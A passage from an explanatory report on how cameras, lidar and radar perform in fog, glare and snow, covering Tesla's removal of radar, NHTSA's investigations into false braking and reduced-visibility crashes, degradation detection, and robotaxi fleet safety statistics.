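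In dense fog, a simple combination of all four sensors scored 10 points below the camera alone. The detector was trained in clear weather, where the sensors agree, so it still relied on lidar when lidar was mostly showing fog. The better version measured the entropy of each small patch of each sensor's data, or how much the values varied, and gave uniform patches less weight. It beat the camera alone by 3 points in dense fog and by 9 to 10 points in every other condition.

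Adding sensors may improve detection more for pedestrians further away. *SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) combines a colour camera, gated camera, lidar and radar, and gives lidar more weight nearby and radar more weight at a distance. For pedestrians 50 to 80 m away, its average precision was higher than the next best method's by 17.2 points in dense fog and 15.6 points in heavy snow. The rival methods didn't all use the same sensors, so the gain may come partly from the gated camera and partly from the way the software combines the data.

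Paek and Kong provide the most complete recent comparison. They used K-Radar, a Korean collection of drives with a camera, lidar and imaging radar, and trained one network to work with any combination of the three. Here the network had to place a box around each car in three-dimensional space:

| Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 40.7% | 84.4% | 41.0% | 45.9% | 56.5% |
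| Lidar | 73.0% | 92.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Camera and radar | 49.1% | 84.6% | 44.6% | 46.0% | 57.2% |
| Camera and lidar | 78.3% | 93.4% | 69.4% | 64.2% | 57.1% |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7% | 95.5% | 71.0% | 74.4% | 65.4% |
| All three | 78.8% | 93.7% | 72.9% | 74.2% | 65.8% |

Comparisons down a column are more reliable than those along a row, because the roads and traffic differ between weather types. The fog scenes must have been easy, since even radar scored twice as high there as in normal weather. Adding radar to lidar raised the score by about 5 points in normal weather and by 11 in heavy snow. The camera contributed most in normal weather and almost nothing in sleet.

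The camera alone scored only 14.9% in normal weather, and Paek and Kong give no camera-only figures for fog, rain or snow. That score is a poor guide to what a camera-only car can do, because the network used a single front camera, shrank its image to 704 by 256 pixels and had to judge distances precisely. The camera branch had also trained only on normal and overcast scenes. In the earlier European test, which scored boxes drawn in the image, the camera beat lidar easily. A car needs to know both what an object is and exactly where it is, and different sensors do better on the two tests.

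On a stricter K-Radar test, which covers a narrower strip of road, Paek and Kong's method scored 73.6% overall with all three sensors, compared with 53.5% for the best earlier lidar-and-radar detector. Their method scored 79.4% in fog, 73.0% in rain, 67.5% in sleet and 66.4% in heavy snow. A newer method that combines the same sensors scored 57.4% overall (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026, *RAF*).

Panwar and colleagues similarly found that adding radar to a camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density in their simulated FogDrive scenes. Their simulation assumed that fog doesn't weaken the radar signal at all, which is nearly true, but the result partly follows from that assumption.

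### Why Tesla removed radar

Tesla stopped using radar in its Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021. By October it had also switched radar off in older cars that joined the test programme for its Full Self-Driving software. Supporters argue that radar readings can conflict with the cameras, that echoes from bridges and signs cause false braking, and that leaving out a sensor makes every car cheaper. According to Teslarati, Elon Musk said in October 2021 that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio).

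The argument about false braking has a sound basis in how older radars work, since they often can't tell a bridge from a stopped lorry. The saving is real too, though radar costs much less than the lidar of that time. The claim about noise depends on how the software combines the readings. Suppose a camera and a radar measure the same quantity with independent errors σ₁ and σ₂. If the software weights each reading by the inverse of its squared error, the combined error is

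combined error = σ₁σ₂ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

When the software weights the two readings by their accuracy, the combined error is always smaller than either error alone. With errors of 2 m and 4 m, it is 1.8 m. Averaging the readings equally raises it to 2.2 m, which is worse than using the better sensor alone.

A poor sensor can therefore reduce the signal-to-noise ratio when the software gives it too much weight. Musk may have been right about Tesla's radar and software in 2021, but radar is not inherently harmful. The sensible weights also depend on the quantity being measured, since radar is better for distance and speed and the camera is better for direction. The formula also assumes that both readings belong to the same object. If the software matches the echo from a bridge to a car in the picture, no choice of weights gives the right distance.

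The European fog test supports both sides of this dispute. In dense fog, its simple combination of four sensors did worse than the camera alone, which fits Tesla's argument, but the weighted combination did better. Musk said in April 2021 that radar was good for "making up for some of the shortfalls of vision", although he wanted Tesla to do without it.

Tesla's restrictions suggest that cameras didn't fully replace radar at first. In an October 2021 email published by Teslarati, Tesla told new members of the test programme that their camera-only cars were temporarily limited to 80 mph on Autopilot and couldn't use the shortest following distance. Teslarati also reported, without giving figures, that early tests favoured cars without radar.

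### The inquiry into unexpected braking

Complaints of false braking rose in the months after Tesla removed radar, which suggests that radar had not been the main cause. NHTSA, the American regulator, opened an investigation on 16 February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars had braked for no apparent reason (NHTSA, 2022). By 4 May, the number had reached 758, according to a letter from the regulator to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022).

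NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation on 29 June 2026. It had received 1,182 complaints about a group of 695,000 cars, and Tesla had recorded 25,731 incidents, but NHTSA identified no crashes. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², more than half that of a firm stop. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, which suggests the cameras were the cause, since shadows don't affect radar.

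The closing document also states that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the change to vision only in mid-2021. This is evidence against dropping radar having cured false braking. It is only weak evidence that dropping radar caused the problem, because the document gives no rates for similar cars with and without radar. Complaints also increased around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news reports, so publicity probably explains some of the rise.

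Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and complaints eventually became rare. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla evidently reduced the problem a great deal without bringing radar back, although ageing cars and fading publicity may have contributed to the decline. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect. The inquiry covered only braking for no reason, so it didn't examine whether cars without radar miss more real obstacles.

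### When a second sensor helps

False alarms and missed obstacles pull in opposite directions when a car has two sensors. Suppose a camera misses 1% of pedestrians and a radar misses 5%, their mistakes are independent, and each causes one false alarm every 10,000 km:

| Rule for braking | Missed pedestrians | False alarms per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 1 |
| Brake if either sensor detects someone | 0.05% | 2 |
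| Brake only if both do | 6% | Almost none |

Braking when either sensor detects a pedestrian cuts missed pedestrians to one-twentieth and doubles false alarms. A company that gets many complaints about false braking may be tempted to require both sensors to agree, or to remove the second sensor. Better software can use the confidence level of each sensor's detections, and brake gently while it collects more data, rather than follow a fixed rule.

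The gain depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, the either-sensor rule misses about 0.14% of pedestrians, nearly three times as many as with independent failures. Dense fog weakens both cameras and lidar because both depend on light, but they complement each other much better in darkness. Radar's weaknesses differ most from those of the other two, which fits its large contribution in sleet and snow, though slush can still cover all three sensors at once.

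The software must also recognise when a sensor has become unreliable. Park and colleagues tested this directly by adding a camera to an existing lidar-and-radar detector. They sorted the K-Radar drives by whether the camera's picture was clear, partly blocked by weather or completely blocked. Average precision, judged from above, was:

| Sensors | Clear picture | Partly blocked | Completely blocked |
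|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| Camera added | 80.2% | 78.1% | 55.6% |
| Camera added, with reliability map | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |

The reliability map estimates how reliable each part of the camera image is and gives less weight to the unreliable parts. To train it, Park and colleagues compared what the camera, lidar and radar recorded at the same places, using images that people had labelled as clear or blocked. Without the map, a blinded camera lowered the score by 3 points with one lidar-and-radar detector and by 8 with another. The map prevented nearly all of the loss with both detectors. When the network learned the map from detection results alone, without the labels, the score was lower than with no map.

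Such training may not carry over to weather that was missing from the training data. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained lidar-and-radar detectors on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them in other conditions. The detector that Park and colleagues built on scored 31.7% in heavy snow. It had scored 53.8% in Park and colleagues' own test, where training included every kind of weather, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways. Li and colleagues' method, which uses radar data to repair lidar data, raised the score to only 35.9% in heavy snow, but from 81.3% to 88.8% in fog. Dense fog and heavy snow are rare on most roads, so a car may well encounter them with software trained on few similar examples.

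## Knowing when the cameras cannot see

A car with a poor view can still drive safely if it slows down enough to stop within the distance it can see. To do that, its software has to detect that the view is poor. Under the earlier assumptions, a car travelling at 108 km/h needs 90 m to stop on a dry road. If fog prevents it from detecting a stopped lorry until 50 m away, and it hasn't slowed, it hits the lorry at about 79 km/h. If it had already slowed to 78 km/h by then, it would have stopped just short.

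Degradation detection is software that checks whether the camera images are still good enough for driving. It can make the car slow down, stop or warn the driver.

### Measuring a bad view

In evenly lit fog, the difference in luminance between a painted line and the asphalt shrinks exponentially with distance. Software can therefore estimate the fog's extinction coefficient b by comparing two stretches of the same line:

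b = ln(D₁ / D₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

where D₁ and D₂ are the luminance differences at distances d₁ and d₂. If the difference at 40 m is 55% of the difference at 20 m, b is 0.03 per metre and the visibility distance is about 100 m. Worn paint or a shadow across the road would distort the result. At night, headlamp light weakens with distance even in clear air, and Sakaino (2023), in *PanopticVis*, notes that the landmarks used by day may disappear altogether.

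*DMRVisNet* (2021) describes a neural network that learns to estimate visibility at every pixel of a foggy image, without needing a painted line. It is intended as a cheaper alternative to the instruments that road authorities install at fixed points.

Dirt on the glass stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves, so a patch that doesn't change for several seconds of driving is probably blocked. A clear sky doesn't change much either, so this test works best on parts of the image that should show the road. *VisibilityNet* (2020) uses a network to classify the dirty parts of an image. NVIDIA's ClearSightNet, a similar network, marks fully blocked areas separately from areas with a reduced view, and calculates what share of the image they cover. NVIDIA suggests that when the share is high, a car could prevent self-driving from starting or prompt the driver to clean the lens.

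However, the share of the image affected is a poor guide to danger. The distant pedestrian in the low-light example covers 280 of about 8 million pixels, or 0.003% of the image, so a smear too small to trigger an alarm can hide them completely.

Software can also use the detector's uncertainty to judge image quality. Many detections with middling confidence suggest a poor image, as does disagreement between networks that interpret the same frame. But networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake with high confidence. A driving model also doesn't necessarily become more cautious when it loses information. In the glare test described earlier, the model's plans covered a slightly longer distance when lasting glare hid the hazard.

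Comparing cameras helps when only one of them has a problem. If a wide-angle front camera detects a lorry and the narrow-view camera beside it does not, the mismatch shows that one of them is wrong. Fog, darkness and low sun affect both cameras at once, so both may miss the lorry, leaving no mismatch to detect. A radar echo from the lorry would reveal the problem, but a camera-only car has no such independent check.

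### An empty road and an unseen obstacle

A detector returns an empty list whether the road is empty or an obstacle is invisible to the camera. In fog with 50 m visibility, an obstacle 90 m away keeps about 0.5% of its contrast, which is less than the shot noise in a single pixel. Beyond the headlamp beam at night, a dark coat and bare asphalt both return almost no light.

An empty list of detected objects is weaker evidence of a clear road when poor visibility makes the detector miss more objects. Suppose one stretch of road in a thousand has a stopped car on it, and the detector finds 95% of such cars in clear air but only 20% in dense fog.

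| Conditions | Chance of a stopped car before looking | Chance after the detector finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Dense fog | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 |

In fog, the cameras' failure to detect an obstacle barely changes the odds that one is there. The planning software needs an estimate of visibility to judge how much weight to give that result. Without one, it may treat the result as good evidence that the road is clear.

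A system can estimate how far its cameras can see by checking whether they detect objects that should be visible, but this estimate may be wrong. On a foggy night, the tail lamps of the car ahead remain visible from far away, so a system that judged its range by them would overestimate how far away it could detect an unlit pedestrian.

Tracking can also help the software detect when the cameras cannot see. If the cameras have followed a car for several seconds and it disappears without turning off or changing lanes, the software should treat the car as possibly still there. Tracking can't help with an obstacle that the cameras never detected.

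### Missed lapses and false alarms

Any degradation detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold catches more lapses but produces more false alarms, and drivers soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

SwRI, a research institute in Texas, trained a network to sort road-camera images into clear and poor visibility, and the network scored about 91%. Suppose a car's software misjudged 9% of clear images and 9% of poor-visibility images, and visibility was poor 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 images, 100 would show poor visibility, and the software would catch 91 of them. It would also raise 891 false alarms among the 9,900 clear images, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

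Waiting for several bad frames in a row removes many false alarms, but fewer than one might expect, because a network that misclassifies a pale wall in one frame will probably do so again in the next. Waiting also delays the car's response, and at 30 m/s the car covers 30 m while its software checks one second of video.

A graded response is better than a single threshold. The car can slow slightly on weak evidence, which does little harm if the evidence is wrong, and sound the loud alarm only on strong evidence. Training data may still be scarce for the conditions that matter. SwRI couldn't collect enough images of dust storms to train on, even in New Mexico, and dust is one of the conditions in the Tesla crashes described below.

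### How much warning a driver needs

A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 m in two seconds. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 75 m to stop, so a two-second warning would be too short even if the brakes were applied immediately. A driver first has to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is wrong and press the pedal.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 6 seconds among those who had been reading. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) found an average of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies. The table applies these times to a car at 30 m/s with an obstacle 60 m ahead.

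| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Speed at the obstacle | Warning needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (computer) | 15 m | 68 km/h | 3.0 s |
| 1.5 s (attentive driver) | 45 m | 97 km/h | 4.0 s |
| 2.7 s (average of the studies) | 81 m | 108 km/h | 5.2 s |
| 6 s (reading, no urgency) | 180 m | 108 km/h | 8.5 s |

The measured times don't apply exactly to a driver supervising a Tesla. Many of the experiments allowed people to look away from the road, which Tesla's drivers must not do, so an attentive supervisor should respond faster. But someone who has watched the system drive well for an hour may not be very attentive. The experiments also usually timed the driver's first steering or braking, which doesn't show whether the driver had understood the danger.

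The car can gain time by slowing as it gives the warning. If it brakes gently at 3 m/s² during the 2.7 seconds a driver takes to respond, and the driver then brakes firmly, it stops in about 110 m instead of 156 m. This is a strong reason for a car to slow down by itself when its view is poor, even with a person supervising.

To give 5.2 seconds' warning, the system has to recognise the problem 156 m before an obstacle that it can't see, which it can do only by detecting the fog or glare itself. By day, a fog bank may be visible from far enough away, but low sun over the crest of a hill can blind a camera within a few frames.

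### The investigation of Tesla

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after identifying four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

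On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Tesla had reported two directly, and the rest came from mandatory crash reports or the media.

The agency also narrowed its definition of the alleged defect. In 2024 its concern was that the system failed to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 it was that degradation detection failed to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The inquiry is therefore about warnings, and NHTSA has not ruled on whether a car may drive with cameras alone.

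NHTSA initially found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with the alert missing or too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Degradation detection could use the loss of a tracked vehicle as a clue, but a vehicle that the cameras never picked up provides no clue.

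Tesla had introduced its degradation detection when it began to remove radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Those three crashes might still have happened, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver or the car responds in time. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had received the update.

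The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related, but hasn't added them to the nine.

### Tesla's figures and the "Radar Saves Us" document

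On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. In one, the agency asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately the system measures speed in each. Tesla has not published those distances, which would show how fast a car could safely drive in each condition.

In another request, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how soon an alert follows, and how long the driver has before FSD switches off. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all. For each crash, Tesla must state the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. Together, these answers would provide real values for a timing calculation like the one above.

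The agency also asks why Tesla softened its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 by changing the colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Softening the alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver watching the road may miss a real warning. In a related request, the agency asks about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including counts of missed and false detections and any trade-offs Tesla observed.

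NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car's own equipment can handle. Its examples are ordinary rain, which wipers can clear, and darkness, which headlamps can light. The investigation may therefore reveal little about the hardest night-time case, a pedestrian in dark clothing beyond the reach of the low beams.

The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA now wants the related emails, test records and technical reports, and considers the document "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly analyses situations in which radar detects what cameras miss. The title fits that reading,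 but the contents are not public, and the document could also list cases that Tesla's engineers wanted to solve with cameras.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. The range figures were still due on 12 August, the original deadline. Neither set of answers seems to be public yet, and the investigation remains open. NHTSA has to complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), but it can close the case without seeking a recall.

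### Why nine crashes give no crash rate

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Nine crashes would mean one every 1.1 million miles if Tesla's cars had driven 10 million miles with FSD in fog, dust and strong glare, but one every 111 million if they had driven a billion. Judging whether FSD was better or worse than people would also require the crash rate for human drivers in the same conditions.

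Even with perfect mileage data, nine crashes are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely, because chance could produce nine if the true average were anywhere between about 4 and 17.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather or light. Tesla's published safety comparisons don't provide that breakdown for the whole fleet. *Article 39*, a set of Tesla safety studies, acknowledges that lighting and other conditions could influence when drivers choose to use FSD. One of the studies separates its results by weather and time of day, but it covers only fixed routes in six European cities.

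The crashes are still useful because they show how the warnings failed in particular cases. An engineer can learn from one late alert without knowing how often alerts come late.

### Tesla's position and its software updates

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, in an edition of the Model S owner's manual, warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance". It adds that the system may drive at a speed that doesn't suit rain or fog, and makes the driver responsible for taking over.

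The company's public statements are much bolder. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". The first post could be literally true and still give drivers too much confidence, because a car can keep moving in a whiteout without being able to stop for an obstacle ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each of 15 such examples implies more capability than the system has.

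Even if Tesla's "photon counting" reduces the number of warnings needed in glare, the car will still have to detect the conditions in which the method fails.

The Tesla patent mentioned in connection with glare, *Fail-safe corrective actions based on vision information for autonomous vehicles* (Balakrishnan, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), describes a sensible way to detect reduced visibility. The software divides each camera image into rectangular blocks, and a network estimates how much visibility each block has lost. The network can also label the cause as haze, rain, smoke or fog. The car can then slow down, tell the driver why, or hand over control. Because each block has its own value, the software can give more weight to a blocked view of the lane ahead than to a blocked view of the sky. The patent doesn't show what software Tesla's cars run.

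The same estimate could reduce false braking. *Issue 411* of Tesletter, a newsletter for Tesla owners, reports that the patented system can recognise when an apparent obstacle is probably an effect of the weather. But the software risks ignoring a real car each time it dismisses a faint shape in the fog.

Several updates since 2024 have concerned poor visibility:

| Version | Change relevant to poor visibility | Source |
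|---|---|---|
| 13.2.1, December 2024 | "Improved camera cleaning" | Release notes copied by Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024) |
| 14.3.2, 2026 | Better understanding of low-visibility scenes; 20% faster reaction time | Release notes copied by EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes* |
| 15, November 2026 | More natural speeds in bad weather; better detection of debris, animals and standing water | Announcement in Chinese, carried by 奇闻风向标 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD v15推出 安全关键性能提升25倍* |

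None of these notes includes a detection distance or an alert time. "More natural" speeds could mean that the car slows down sooner in fog, which would be valuable, or that it is less hesitant.

Tesla claims that version 15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that the company doesn't say what it is comparing the new version with. The improvement may be large, but the figure can't be applied specifically to fog or glare. Version 15 also shows a live reconstruction of the street on the car's screen. An attentive driver might notice that a lorry is missing from it, but only by looking away from the road.

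Some evidence suggests that Tesla's cars already respond in stages. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025), a fan-site post, describes one owner's drive through a heavy downpour. The car didn't show the "FSD Degraded" message, but it limited its top speed and told the driver it had detected poor road conditions. This is the right kind of response, but we can't tell from one drive how reliably it happens or whether the speed was low enough.

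### Limits that are not faults

A camera facing a low sun can work as specified and still miss a lorry. Engineers deal with such cases under ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, as well as hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

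Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as low sun over a wet road, that turn a design weakness into dangerous behaviour. When they find one, they can improve the sensors or software, have the car slow down or hand control to the driver, or bar the system from driving in that condition. Then they test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The standard also requires road tests, simulation and analysis of what happens after the cars go on sale, to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet. Degradation detection can help with these conditions if it measures the loss of visibility directly. A system that recognises only fog, rain, snow and smoke might miss a cloud of dust.

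Handing control to the driver reduces the risk only if drivers can respond in time. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its research on driver reaction times and for the kinds of misuse it considered when designing FSD. Too much trust in the system is a foreseeable problem, especially among drivers who have read that it works in all conditions.

Under ISO 21448, carmakers choose and justify their own criteria. The standard doesn't set a minimum detection distance in fog or a maximum delay for an alert, so two cars developed under it may perform very differently in the same fog.

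### When there is no driver to warn

When a driverless car's cameras can't see well, the car has to respond on its own, because alerting the passenger doesn't help. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger couldn't take over even with plenty of warning.

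Both kinds of detection error are also more serious in a driverless car. When degradation detection misses a lapse in a supervised car, the driver may still see the danger, but a driverless car has nobody to correct the miss. A false alarm that would only annoy a driver may stop a driverless car in traffic and strand its passenger. The maker can't avoid misses simply by setting a very low detection threshold, because a car that often stops in the road is itself a hazard.

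To stop safely, a car also needs time and some remaining visibility. A car that slows steadily from 54 km/h to a halt over 10 seconds travels 75 m, during which it has to find the edge of the road and check for cyclists. If it waits until the cameras can see almost nothing, it must pull over from memory or stop in its lane, where a driver behind it in the fog may not see it.

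## Why the limits weigh more on driverless fleets

Suppose an automated car fails to see an obstacle, and would hit it, once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter this failure about once in 800 years. A fleet that gives 500,000 five-mile rides a week drives 2.5 million miles weekly, so it would encounter one about once a month. A passenger's risk per mile is the same in a fleet of any size, but the company that runs the large fleet will face the failure repeatedly and has to plan for it.

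Drivers in a supervised fleet can catch some of its lapses. Tesla says its customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in 2025. At one lapse per 10 million miles, that would mean about 200 lapses, and if drivers caught 95% of them, about 10 would end in a crash. A driverless fleet of Waymo's size, at 3.9 million miles a week, would drive only about a tenth as far in a year and have about 20 lapses, but all 20 would end in a crash because no driver would be there to catch them.

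### The miles needed for proof

If lapses happen at random, once in X miles on average, the chance of driving M miles without one is

chance of no lapse = e^(−M/X)

This probability falls to 5% when M is X × ln 20, or about 3X. To rule out a rate above one in X miles with 95% confidence, a company therefore has to drive about 3X miles without a lapse. If one lapse occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7X miles.

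Proving safety in fog takes far longer because a fleet rarely drives in fog. If fog makes up 1% of its driving, the fleet needs 100 times as many total miles. The table uses Waymo's average pace in the second quarter of 2026 and Tesla's best driverless week up to late October.

| Rate to rule out | Miles without an event | At 3.9 million miles a week | At 558,000 miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lapse in 10 million miles | 30 million | 8 weeks | 1 year |
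| One pedestrian death in 490 million miles (the American average) | 1.5 billion | 7 years | 50 years |
| One lapse in 10 million miles of fog | 3 billion | 15 years | 100 years |

No company will keep its software unchanged for 15 years, and each update makes the older miles weaker evidence. A company can drive in fog on purpose, or simulate it. It can also take measurements that don't require waiting for a crash. For example, an afternoon on a test track is enough to measure how far away the car detects a dark dummy in fog of known density.

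### One fog bank, a thousand cars

Human drivers differ in eyesight, caution and knowledge of the road. Robotaxis in one fleet usually have the same sensors and software, so when one can't see, the others nearby probably can't either.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each is unable to see well enough 1% of the time. If these periods were independent, about 10 cars would be in trouble at any one time, and seldom more than 20. If they all came from citywide fog, all 1,000 cars would be in trouble together 1% of the time, and none otherwise. The average is 10 in both cases, but 20 remote assistants who each need two minutes per car could help 10 cars in two minutes, while 1,000 cars would take them 100 minutes.

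Low sun can affect many cars at once, since it faces every car on a westbound street during the same part of the evening, often in rush hour. A software update can also give every car in a fleet the same new flaw overnight, though it can deliver a repair just as fast.

Extra sensors don't remove this problem. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this, and the surge of requests caused delays. Cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service. Lidar didn't help, because the cars were detecting the junctions well enough.

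### Driving on, slowing down or suspending service

When visibility drops, an operator can let its cars drive on, slow them down or take them off the road. Slowing down works well in town, where a car at 54 km/h needs only about 26 m to stop. On a motorway, it creates a risk of being hit from behind. If a robotaxi slows to 54 km/h while the traffic behind it does 108 km/h, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds has to notice it from at least 41 m away on a dry road, or 51 m on a wet one. Thick fog leaves little margin, although the robotaxi's tail lamps help. An operator can avoid this risk by keeping its cars off motorways in fog.

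Suspending service in fog prevents crashes in the fleet's own cars, but some passengers will ride through the fog in human-driven cars instead. The lost fares depend mainly on the climate. If 1,000 cars each give 20 rides a day at $15, a full day's suspension costs $300,000. Fog that stops the cars for 1% of the year would cost about $1.1 million, or 1% of annual revenue, which an operator can bear. A city where snow stops the cars for two months is a much less attractive market.

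The operator also has to get the cars off the road. Any that stop in a lane may block buses and ambulances. If staff have to fetch all 1,000 cars and each takes half an hour, a team of 20 needs 25 hours. Operators therefore do better to act on a forecast, while the cameras still work well enough for the cars to park themselves.

### Night and weather limits in service

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin used to stop at 11 p.m. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) links this curfew to reduced visibility at night and reports that Tesla now offers rides around the clock in every city it serves. The longer hours don't show how far the cameras can see in the dark, because a robotaxi travelling at 54 km/h on a lit street needs much less range than a car on an unlit main road. When the service launched in June 2025, Tesla also warned riders in its terms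 that bad weather could limit or stop it.

Waymo's limits have more to do with roads and climate. It allowed motorway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, and in November 2026 it paused that too (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo also notes that the cities in its safety comparison get no appreciable snow, so its record doesn't show how well its cars drive in winter, even with lidar and radar.

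### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the strongest safety record of any driverless fleet. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The figure compares Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Waymo also counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where it estimates human drivers would have had about 58.

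The human rate includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's reduction was larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%), mostly because San Francisco's human rate was far higher, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles against 2.49 in Los Angeles.

IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the night braking tests, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only the crashes in official reports from 2021 to 2024 that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate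 was 4% higher than for people, though the sample there was small.

Waymo's cars are thus very probably safer than the average driver on the streets they use. It is much harder to tell how much of that is due to lidar and radar. A computer doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, whichever sensors it has, and Waymo also relies on detailed maps and remote support staff. Extra sensors could help explain its 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, but so could constant attention and careful speeds.

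The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day either, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. Waymo cites research showing that crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than private cars, the 82% understates their advantage. Testing the sensors would require crash and mileage data broken down by light and weather, ideally for two fleets that differ only in their sensors.

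### Tesla's crash reports

Tesla's driverless record is too short for a firm verdict. In July 2026 the company reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even with no incidents of any kind, that distance would rule out only a rate above one incident in about 127,000 miles.

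Reports to NHTSA list more crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 24 of them involving cars without a safety monitor. Three of those 24 happened each month from May to July, so Tesla presumably didn't consider the early ones notable. Another nine happened in August and six in September, by which time the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles.

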